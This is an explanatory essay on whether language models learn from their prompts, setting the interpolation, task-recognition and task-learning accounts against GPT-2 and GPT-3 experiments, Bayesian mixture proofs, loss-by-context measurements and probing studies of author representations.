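# Does language modelling require learning from the prompt? The theory, the experiments, and tests with new definitions

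## What learning from the prompt means, and the rival accounts

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of human writing, and people then use it by giving it a text, called the prompt, to continue. The prompt often contains something that the training text probably did not, such as a made-up word with its meaning, a private code, or a few worked examples of an odd task. Models frequently use such material correctly, and researchers disagree about how they do it. Some hold that predicting human text well requires a model to infer, from the text so far, who is writing, what they want and what their words mean. Others hold that the model blends or retrieves patterns stored in training, and that the prompt only selects among them.

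The dispute involves two questions, which are whether models learn from their prompts at all and whether next-token prediction, the main way of training them, causes them to. Evidence on one question is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. A model might learn very well from prompts but owe that ability to a later stage of its training.

### Next-token prediction and its score

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it. Taking a text one token at a time loses nothing, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

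p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, start from this identity; their paper introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2.

Training lowers a score called the log loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three, and 1 gives zero. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and researchers usually report the average. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reports 0.93 bits per character on a standard test text called enwik8, against a previous record of 0.99. A model that gave every actual character a probability a little above one half would score about the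 same.

Using the prompt can help a model predict the next word. Suppose a web page reads "dog = chien, cat = chat, bread =" and the next word is "pain". A model that expects ordinary English might give "pain" a probability of 1/1024, for a loss of ten bits. A model that has picked up the French pattern might give it 1/2, for a loss of one bit. Training favours any computation that reduces the loss by those nine bits, whether it is a memory of many similar word lists or a general ability to infer the rule a page is following. Most of the disagreement arises because training does not specify which computation the model should use.

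### Weights, activations and stages of training

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, 1.5 billion of them in GPT-2. Training uses gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes afresh from each prompt. In-weight learning is what training has stored in the weights. In-context learning is improvement on a task caused by material in the prompt, with the weights unchanged, so the improvement exists only in the activations and lasts only as long as the prompt.

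*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a paper on how people and neural networks build new combinations from familiar parts, describes training as an outer loop that changes the weights, and learning from the prompt as an inner loop that runs in the activations. The inner loop can be quite different from the outer one, including in its learning rate and biases. So the fact that training is slow and takes enormous quantities of text is not evidence against rapid learning from a prompt.

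A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner, either by training it on examples of instructions and good responses or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The early papers in this dispute tested base models.

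### From GPT-2 to the reply of 2021

Radford and colleagues noted that a system that performs many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), not just p(output | input), since the same English sentence might need to be translated or summarised. A writer can state the task in the text itself, and ordinary web pages contain many accidental demonstrations, such as a news story that quotes a politician in French and then gives the English. Radford and colleagues conjectured that a model with enough capacity would "begin to learn to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in natural language sequences", because doing so would help it to predict them.

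In support, they argued that a purpose-built translator is scored only on the French half of each line, while a language model is scored on the whole line, so a perfect predictor of the line is also a perfect translator. The argument leaves open whether training ever gets near that perfect predictor. In their preliminary experiments on a toy version of the problem, large models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

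The results for GPT-2 were mixed. When the experimenters put "TL;DR:" after a news article, the model produced something like a summary, and its score on a measure of word overlap with human summaries fell by 6.4 points when they left the hint out. For translation, they gave it example pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence". On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale to 100, it scored 5 into French and 11.5 into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 into English. Even these low scores were surprising, since the experimenters had tried to filter out foreign pages and found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of training text. On questions about a passage, the model matched or beat three of four trained baselines, but its errors suggested that it used crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question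 with a name from the passage. The summarisation result is decent evidence that the text of a prompt can make a model perform a task. None of these tests shows a model acquiring a task that its training text lacked, though that was not part of the conjecture.

The stronger suggestion came a year later in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The researchers put solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and asked GPT-3 to solve one more without changing any weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Across 42 benchmarks, the benefit of examples tended to grow with model size, but on some tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance.

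Although the title calls the models learners, Brown and colleagues say their terms are meant to stay neutral between learning a new task from scratch and recognising one seen in training. They put the possibilities on a spectrum. They write that translation must be learned in training, and they thought unscrambling words and using nonsense words were the tasks most likely to be learned on the spot. Their seven-point gain on trivia questions probably belongs near the recognition end, because solved questions about other subjects can hardly teach the answer to a new one. The examples more likely helped by making clear what kind of answer to give.

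Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, generalized that reading, arguing that GPT-3 is "often not actually learning the task during run time" and that the examples instead locate a task the model has already learned. If so, a well-written prompt without examples should do as well as a prompt with them, which they tested on French-to-English translation. Their prompt was the word "French", a colon and the sentence, followed by the word "English" and a colon. With no examples, it scored 33.3 BLEU on Curie, a GPT-3 model, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's original format with ten examples. Adding one example to the new prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

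This result is not enough to support the claim. On Babbage, a smaller model, the ten examples scored higher, 25.1 to 23.5, and the best score that OpenAI had published for a model of roughly Curie's size, with 64 examples, was 38.3. Reynolds and McDonell had noticed that in many failures without examples, the model continued in French or printed blanks instead of translating badly. They suggested removing such cases to see whether the advantage of 64 examples would vanish, but left that test for later. The choice of task is a larger problem, because nobody could learn French from ten sentences, and Brown and colleagues had already attributed translation to training. The experiment shows that examples can work by locating a task the model already learned in training, but it provides little evidence about nonsense words, where the two sides differ.

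### Three accounts

The interpolation account is the view that outputs are blends of stored training examples or stored tasks near the prompt. It is appealing because a training corpus is so large that it is likely to contain something close to almost any prompt. What seems novel may only seem so because any one person has read so little of the corpus. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a magazine review of the early research, asks "what is left but to recombine?" if nothing is really outside the range of the training data for a large enough model, though it does not adopt this view.

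On the task-recognition account, the model uses the prompt to identify a task it has already learned. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) define pure task recognition as the case where the model's answer depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. For example, film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough for the model to identify the task as sentiment classification, even if the labels are shuffled. Xie and colleagues describe a related idea in Bayesian terms, with the examples as evidence about which learned concept applies.

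Some holders of this view go further and reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights. Sewon Min, who led an influential experiment with randomised labels, told The Gradient that if learning means gaining an ability one did not have before, "learning has to be with gradient updates". Under this definition, in-context learning is not learning, whatever the experiments show. The definition is consistent, but it leaves open whether a model can come to follow a mapping that its weights did not contain, which experiments can test.

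On the task-learning account, the model learns from the prompt by acquiring a mapping, meaning or rule that the weights did not hold. The pairing of inputs with labels is then essential, because nothing else carries the new information. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism they call implicit finetuning. Ordinary finetuning uses examples to compute how the weights should change, then changes them. On their analysis, a model that reads examples in a prompt computes something equivalent to such a change, a "meta-gradient", and applies its effect within the activations without changing the stored weights. They compared in-context learning with real finetuning on real tasks and found that the two behaved similarly in several respects. The mechanism would produce this similarity, but two different procedures can also arrive at similar answers.

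The line between recognition and learning is less firm than the definitions suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which appears to learn a new mapping may be tracing the pattern back to concepts from training, and that this could be called an advanced form of task recognition. *From Frege to chatGPT* similarly notes that a problem may be new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer one. A model that has seen many thousands of definitions in training is well practised at using them. The part worth testing is how it handles the content of a new definition, which can only come from the prompt.

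A single model can also fit more than one account. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities in the same models during training. They found that the two abilities compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### What "interpolation" can mean

People who say that language models interpolate may mean any of three things. The first is interpolation between stored examples, where the output is a kind of average of particular training passages that resemble the prompt. The second is interpolation between stored tasks, where the model holds whole procedures, such as translating into French or writing formally, and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. This is task recognition, except that the model blends tasks instead of choosing one. The third is recombining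 known operations, such as copying, negating, comparing and counting, in an order that no training text used.

The last of these is hardly a rival to task learning. If recombining known steps counts as interpolation, a model could learn an entirely new rule from its prompt and still be interpolating. A mathematician who follows an unfamiliar proof also combines steps she already knows, and Brown and colleagues remark that it is unclear what even humans learn from scratch.

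Interpolation has an exact definition in geometry. If each training example is a point in a space of d dimensions, the convex hull of those points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A new point is a case of interpolation if it lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses this definition to argue that interpolation almost never occurs in more than about 100 dimensions. It relies on a theorem about points scattered evenly in a ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion at d = 100. GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions the formula requires more examples than any conceivable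 corpus could contain.

In their experiments, they took the 512-dimensional internal representations of a trained image network and kept only some of the dimensions, chosen at random. With 10 dimensions, at least 90% of test images in each of three datasets lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. Such networks classify new images well, so being outside the hull evidently does not prevent good performance.

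*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images only look high-dimensional and often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this by placing points along a single bent line through many dimensions. New points on the line still fell outside the hull unless the dataset was exponentially large, so the convex-hull definition has the same problem even when the data lie on a surface with few dimensions. The reply does suggest what people wanted "interpolation" to mean. Most people would use the word for filling the gap between two close neighbours on the bent line, even if the new point lies outside the hull.

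The geometric objection therefore defeats one definition of interpolation but not the interpolation account itself, which needs a better definition. Anyone who holds that account has to specify, before the test, what the model stores and what counts as near. Otherwise they could attribute every success to some neighbour that nobody has found.

### One invented word

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "A drosk is a spoon with which its present owner has never eaten," and no training text contains the word or the same idea under another name. Two questions follow. Carla has had a spoon for ten years and has used it only to measure paint. Is it a drosk? Ben eats with his spoon every day and then sells it to Dana. Is it a drosk on the day of the sale? By the definition, both answers are yes.

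If the model blends stored passages about spoons, it will write fluent sentences in which people stir soup with a drosk, but it will have no particular tendency to answer the two questions correctly. If it recognises a known task and a known concept, it will do better. It will recognise that someone is defining a word and treat "drosk" as roughly "unused spoon", which works for a spoon still in its box. But it will give the wrong answer for Carla's spoon, which has been used for ten years, and for Ben's, which has been used for a lot of soup. A model that has learned the meaning from the prompt will answer yes to both questions, and will change its answers if the experimenter replaces "never" with "often".

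Ownership, eating and negation are all familiar, so recombining known operations would lead to the same answers as task learning, and no score on these questions could separate the two. Correct answers would be evidence against two other accounts, that the model blends nearby passages or that it substitutes a ready-made concept, because the questions are chosen so that the nearest stored neighbour gives the wrong answer. One word proves little, since a model could say yes twice by luck.

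### Why the strongest models are poor witnesses

Developers train today's leading models on next-token prediction and then heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or useful answers regardless of how well the model predicts human text. A model rewarded on many problems, each with its own terms and conditions, could have learned from that training to read definitions closely. If such a model handles "drosk" perfectly, the result is good evidence that models can learn from prompts. That result alone does not show that next-token prediction requires this ability, or even that it produced it.

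Post-training may weaken some of a base model's abilities as well as add to them. Pan and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning strengthened models' reliance on the usual meanings of words more than it improved their ability to learn new mappings. A post-trained model could therefore do worse than its base model on a word used in an unusual sense.

The cleaner evidence about next-token prediction comes from base models and from small models trained from scratch on prediction alone. The original GPT-3 is a base model; in 2020 Brown and colleagues mentioned reinforcement learning only as a direction for future work. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose versions of GPT-3 without instruction tuning. If such a model learns from the prompt, training on prediction was enough to produce that ability, given the model's training text and architecture. The stronger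 claim that every good predictor must have the ability requires an argument about the loss itself. Failure is harder to interpret, because the base models in these early papers are weak by current standards and a better predictor might succeed.

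## The mathematical case that prediction requires inference from context

Radford and colleagues conjectured that a language model would learn to infer tasks from text because doing so helps it predict. A short proof in probability theory supports this conjecture by showing that an ideal predictor must behave as if it made such inferences. It is less clear how much of the proof applies to a real model reading a definition that nobody has written before.

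### Text from a mixture of sources

Suppose that every text in the training data comes from some source z. The source might be an author, a topic, a language or a rule that the page follows. A reader sees only its effect on the words, so z is a latent variable, an unobserved fact that affects what comes next. Write c for the text so far and x for the next token. Then

p(x | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) × p(x | z, c)

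Each source z has its own prediction, p(x | z, c), and the overall prediction is a weighted average of these. The weight p(z | c) is the probability that the text comes from source z, given the text so far. Before the first token, this is how common the source is. Each new token updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source assigned to the token, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A source that keeps predicting badly soon has almost no weight.

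Only the true probabilities give the lowest average log loss, so the best possible next-token prediction is the average of the possible sources' predictions, weighted by how probable each source is given the context. A model with the lowest possible loss must give the same probabilities as a reader who infers the source from the context, even if nothing inside the model looks like Bayes' rule.

The cost of neglecting the context also has an exact form. Suppose that a model uses only a part of the context, u, such as the last five words. The lowest average loss it can reach is H(X | U), the average uncertainty in bits about the next token for someone who has only u. With the whole context, the lowest is H(X | C). The difference is

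H(X | U) − H(X | C) = I(X ; C | U)

which is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the whole context, given the part that the model uses. It is the number of bits per token that the neglected text would have saved on average, and it is zero only if that text makes no difference to the prediction. Where older text bears on the next token only through what it reveals about the source, all of this loss comes from failing to infer the source.

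### An example with two sources

In a simple example, each sequence comes from one of two equally common sources. Source A emits a 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise a 0, while source B emits a 1 with probability 0.1. At the first token, the predictor has no evidence about the source, so its best prediction is 50:50 and its loss is one bit. If the first token is a 1, the probability of source A rises to 0.9, and the probability of another 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The average loss on the second token is then 0.68 bits, and by symmetry it is the same after a 0. With more evidence, the average loss falls towards 0.469 bits per token. Even a predictor that knows the source has this average loss, because the tokens are still partly random.

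| Token | Average loss of the best predictor (bits) | Excess over knowing the source | Total excess so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.120 | 0.862 |
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.060 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.035 | 0.957 |
| Limit | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |

The total excess approaches one bit but never exceeds it, because the mixture gives any text at least half the probability that the true source gives it, and halving a probability adds one bit of loss. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the general form of this bound, in which the total excess is at most −log₂ p(z) for a source with prior probability p(z). If there are a million equally likely sources, not knowing the true one in advance adds at most about 20 bits to the predictor's total loss.

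Ignoring the context increases the loss much more. Over 100 tokens, a model that always predicts 50:50 has a total loss of 100 bits, compared with about 48 for the best predictor and about 47 for a predictor that knows the source. The incentive to infer the source is therefore large, and it grows with the length of the text. The incentive to infer it quickly is small, because a model that ignored the context for ten tokens and then used all of it perfectly would lose only about four bits more than the best predictor, however long the text.

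### How training can produce this predictor

Nobody has to tell the model what the sources are. Ortega and colleagues analysed memory-based meta-learning, in which a network with a memory trains on many short tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The trainer draws a source at random, lets it generate a sequence, scores the network's prediction of each item by log loss, and adjusts the weights. The score depends only on the sequence, so the network can improve only by using earlier items to predict later ones. If the network can represent the best predictor and training reaches the minimum, the network learns to compute the weighted average above. It then adapts to each new sequence using only its memory, while its weights stay fixed.

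Training a language model has the same form, with documents in place of the sequences, although nobody designed the sources.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a network of 20 memory cells that predicted the tosses of coins with unknown biases. If every bias is equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads, after h heads in n tosses, is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Three heads in four tosses therefore give 2/3, whatever their order. When the researchers plotted the trained network's memory states, they formed a grid that closely resembled the possible counts of heads and tails. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on a wider set of prediction and gambling tasks. The trained agents behaved like exact Bayesian ones, and each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. The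 exact answer can be computed for these tasks, but not for predicting English text.

### Loss curves calculated in advance

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, apply the argument to language models. The training loss is a sum over positions in the text, and a model that minimises the sum must reach the lowest possible loss at every position. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position, that lowest loss never rises as the context grows, and it generally falls. The paper treats this fall as the essence of in-context learning, and concludes that it is "mathematically inevitable" for a model that minimises its loss.

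The conclusion follows, but partly because the definition of in-context learning is broad. One of their artificial sources never emits two 1s in a row. A model that has stored this rule predicts better after seeing a single token, and their definition counts that as learning in context. Both sides of the dispute accept that models can do this.

Their more interesting cases involve non-ergodic data, in which a single sequence, however long, does not have the statistics of the whole collection. The two sources above are an example, since a sequence from source A is about 90% ones while the collection is half ones. A web crawl is another, because no single page resembles the average of all pages. In such data, a reader always has to infer something about which part of the collection a text belongs to, such as its language, genre or author's attitude.

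Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on artificial sources for which they could calculate the best possible loss at every position. During training, the measured loss curves converged on the calculated ones. With a single biased coin, earlier tosses carry no information about the next, so the best possible loss is the same at every position. With a mixture of N coins of evenly spaced biases, the average excess loss came closer, as N grew, to halving each time the number of tosses doubled.

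When the coin drawn from this mixture is fair, the loss first rises with context and only later falls, because the first toss makes a biased coin look more likely and it takes further tosses to correct this. The trained transformers showed the same rise and fall. A model's loss on one source therefore depends on all the other sources in its training, even when it makes ideal use of the evidence. The temporary rise is a strong test of the theory, because a vague claim that models "use context" would not have predicted it.

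### Prompts that look like no document

The examples so far test a model on the same kind of sequence it was trained on. A prompt made of solved examples is different, because almost no document is a series of unrelated questions with their answers. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) set out to prove that inference from context can still work despite this mismatch.

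"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models each training document as having a latent concept, which determines the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. A concept might correspond to short biographies, which typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" follows this pattern within each example but jumps from a nationality to a new name between examples, which biographies seldom do. Every example therefore provides some evidence for the right concept, along with some misleading evidence from each jump to the next example.

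The theorem compares two quantities for each rival concept: the average number of bits by which a single example favours the right concept, and an upper bound on the errors that the start of the example and the join can introduce. If the first exceeds the second for every rival, each further example shrinks the rivals' relative weight by some factor on average. For instance, if an example carries five bits of evidence against a rival and the errors amount to at most three, each example divides the rival's weight by about four, and ten examples divide it by about a million. As the number of examples grows without limit, the most probable answer under the training distribution becomes the most probable answer for the task in the prompt. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join, and that evidence comes from the inputs as well as from the pairing of inputs with answers.

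This result assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts, and that every transition between hidden states is possible under that concept. If some transitions were impossible, an odd join between examples in the prompt could rule out the right answer. The result also concerns text from hidden Markov models, which is much simpler than English. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained sequence models can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but rightly denies that Xie and colleagues have a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) is one attempt to extend the account to practical models, and treats a large model's output as inference over latent concepts.

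To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with the length of each example. In-context learning failed when they trained a network on only one concept, as the theory predicts, because there was no concept to infer. It also failed when they trained on random transitions, so varied token sequences are not enough without a shared concept behind each document. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar format interferes with prediction at first, which could also explain why adding one example to Reynolds and McDonell's translation prompt worsened its results.

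### The same loss from different mechanisms

The proof does not show which mechanism a model uses, as an experiment by Riechers and colleagues illustrates. They generated texts of filler words in which "Mr." was always followed by "Wonka" in half of the texts and by "Dursley" in the other half. After one occurrence of a name, a trained transformer predicted the same name with high confidence when "Mr." appeared again. Transformers can do this with induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The researchers also trained a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time into a fixed-size memory and cannot implement induction heads. It reached nearly the same loss as the transformer at every position.

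Suppose that a text contains "Mr. Zorbel", a name from neither set of texts. A network that copies whatever followed "Mr." last time will predict "Zorbel" after the next "Mr.", while a network that has only learned to identify which of two kinds of text it is reading will keep predicting Wonka or Dursley. Both would have had the lowest possible loss in training. Riechers and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their claims to text of the kind in the training data, because a low training loss does not determine how a network will behave on sequences that could not occur in training.

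Whether a novel definition falls within the limit depends on what one means by the training distribution. If it means the texts that people might write, it includes future textbooks and slang, and an ideal predictor has to handle definitions that nobody has written yet. If it means the finite collection on which a model trained, the proof does not require the model to handle new definitions, and a model could in principle get an even lower loss on that collection by memorising it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that gradient descent finds a solution that generalises from the sample to the kind of text the sample came from. This premise is plausible, since models predict unseen pages well, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from the mixture equation. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) begins to address this with a theory that links the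 amount of training data to the length of the prompt, though its results are for a simplified transformer that attends to all tokens equally.

Real models also stop short of the optimum. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimum. In the worst case, the number of histories that a network must tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and success depends on the network's architecture, its memory and the method of optimisation. The theory shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but a model that stops short of the optimum may have learned only the part of the inference that most reduces its prediction error.

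### How much loss is at stake

Researchers can measure how much inference from context improves prediction. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured several models' loss on ordinary English after different amounts of preceding text. On web pages, the loss per character kept falling out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the curve reflects the text more than any particular model. On poetry, the loss did seem to level off.

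*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended the measurement to long books and scientific documents. Every doubling of the context lowered the loss, and the fitted exponents imply that each doubling brings between 77% and 83% of the gain from the one before. All four models were base models, so post-training cannot explain the gains. The gains are small, and the differences in loss between documents or between passages are many times larger.

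Loss should fall if models gradually infer latent variables. Scheibner and colleagues consider a version in which each text draws its words from one of many "bags", and a reader identifies the bag more and more precisely. This could explain the whole curve only if words from a single bag were remarkably predictable, at less than half a bit per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) instead attributes the slow decline to inferring the grammar behind a text. Its equations fit the measured curves about equally well over a wide range of parameter values, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Copying a character's name from an earlier chapter would also lower the loss, without any inference about the author or the grammar.

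Lufkin and colleagues found evidence that earlier text helps prediction through more than its vocabulary. When they shuffled chunks of the earlier text but kept the nearest chunk in place, it helped less, though part of this effect may come from the models' unfamiliarity with shuffled text. They also found a different pattern in computer code and in proofs written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. In code, the gain from each doubling of the context stayed roughly flat up to about a kilobyte, and in Lean it peaked at a few hundred bytes before falling. This may be partly because programs and formal proofs constantly use names defined within them.

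For novel definitions in ordinary prose, the incentive is probably tiny. Suppose a 10,000-token document defines a new word, and using the definition reduces the loss on 20 later tokens by five bits each. The total reduction is 100 bits, or 0.01 bits per token. If the average loss is three bits per token, a model that failed to use the definition would have a loss only 0.3% higher, which a researcher looking at the average would hardly notice.

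There is some evidence that averages hide abilities of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites several studies in which models' average scores for predicting long texts did not track how well they understood those texts. A revised measure that counts only the tokens sensitive to context tracked understanding much better. Xie and colleagues' results with small networks also support this. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text, 1.33, but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%. The error ranges of the two accuracies overlap, so the comparison is weak on its own. But an older type of recurrent network had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, and an accuracy of 96%. Prompts are improbable sequences under the training distribution, so the loss on ordinary documents provides little information about how well a model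 handles them.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context made over 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting, and these always outnumbered the tokens that became harder. The benefit of distant text is therefore spread across many tokens. Many of those improvements could be slight, though, and a model could improve generally by identifying the topic while still failing to use definitions.

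A small incentive can still have an effect if training goes on for long enough. Scheibner and colleagues trained one of their models themselves and tracked its loss throughout training. The loss at short context lengths soon came close to its final value, while the loss at long context lengths improved much more slowly, as one would expect if training first learns whatever reduces the loss most. The incentive is also larger for a general skill than for any single definition. A definition that appears in only one document is hardly worth storing in the weights, because it will not help predict any other document. A procedure for reading and applying definitions would save a few bits in every document that contains one, so training on trillions of tokens would reinforce the procedure many times.

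### Known sources and new ones

Bayesian inference can only move weight among the hypotheses it starts with. The two sources from the worked example show how strict this limit is. Give their ideal predictor the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A person would see the pattern within a few tokens. The predictor shifts its weight towards source A after each 1 and returns to 50:50 after each 0. It pays one bit for every 1 and 2.47 bits for every 0, an average of 1.74 bits per token. This is worse than ignoring the context altogether, and a million more tokens would not help, because neither of its hypotheses alternates. (A real network trained on these sources might do something else, since a run of 100 alternating tokens is so improbable that it would never have met one.)

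For this reason, *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) places the framework of Xie and colleagues under skill recognition, its name for what amounts to task recognition. Xie and colleagues' own experiment supports that reading, because in-context learning failed when they wrote prompts from five new concepts. However, training on only five concepts puts little pressure on a network to develop a general method, so later experimenters varied the number of training tasks.

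The same mathematics covers cases that are harder to call recognition. For example, the ideal predictor for coins of every possible bias may be tested on a coin that comes up heads 37% of the time, when no training sequence used exactly that bias. After enough tosses, the predictor will still give heads a probability close to 0.37. Its weights encode how coins behave in general, and the prompt supplies this coin's bias. By any ordinary standard, it has learned something from the prompt, although only a single number.

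Hypothesis spaces can be far richer than this. Ortega and colleagues discuss one that treats every computer program as a possible source and gives shorter programs more weight. This space contains every rule that a computer can follow, so it excludes almost nothing, but no practical system can carry out the full calculation. The initial weights then matter a great deal. Ortega and colleagues point out that 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with 29, and give a polynomial that produces this sequence. People expect 5 because they find the simpler rule more likely from the start.

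What a model can learn from the prompt therefore depends on whether its hypotheses are more like a list of known tasks or more like a set of parts that it can combine. A model with only a list could not learn the meaning of "drosk". If a model can combine parts, inferring that meaning from the prompt is both Bayesian inference and task learning. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest, as a possibility for future work, that a model that had learned general operations such as copying and reordering might handle combinations of form and content absent from its training data. The mixture equation holds for either kind of hypothesis space, so it does not determine which kind training on human text produces.

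## Evidence that models infer who is writing and to what end

An ideal predictor weighs the possible sources of a text by how well each one fits the text so far. The source of ordinary prose is usually a person with beliefs and a reason for writing. Researchers have examined the activations of trained models to find out whether they represent such a person.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

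Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models, in predicting the next word, sometimes infer a rough and partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then influences what they write, much as a person's intentions influence what she writes. To plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else someone with this belief would say, although the belief is false and rare in the training data. Andreas does not claim that the model itself has a view about rutabagas. People who disagree with one another wrote its training text, so there is no reason to expect it to have a single view.

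Andreas illustrates the claims with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author, whose type is not labelled. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles and sampled new ones from it. 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and the rest only with type O. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, a network that ignored earlier statements would write an article consistent with type A or type B only about once in 500 attempts. The network was therefore using earlier statements to choose later ones.

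Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from a model's activations. It identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the activations at the fifth token. If each token is one statement, no reader could do better, because a type O author begins with five one-sided statements one time in 16 and then looks like type A or B. But checking whether statements from both sets have appeared would give the same accuracy without the network. The probe shows that the activations contain information about the author, but the network might have done no more than retain the words it read.

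To show that a model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe the output. Andreas set the network's starting activations to their average over type A articles. Given no text, the network then produced type A statements in 89% of samples.

Andreas finds the same pattern in a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activation of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, although the training text contained no star ratings. Fixing the unit at a high value made the network generate praise, and a low value produced complaints. This is good evidence for both claims, but a favourable attitude is a very small part of what an author intends. Andreas describes the known cases as narrow slices of belief and intention.

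### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. These intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. The training text contains only the expressions, so more text would not help.

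Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, who exchange messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only send a stock compliment. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus would fail, because it has never connected the words to any object. They also imagine training a model on English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

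Much of the apparent conflict with Andreas comes from the definition of meaning. His claims require only an internal variable that differs between authors and affects the output. The unit in the review network is such a variable, whether or not the network connects words like "trousers" to the things they refer to. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus learns "a reflection of A and B's communicative intents", which is close to Andreas's approximate and partial representation. The octopus could infer from A's messages that she is frightened and wants advice, because that would help it predict B's reply.

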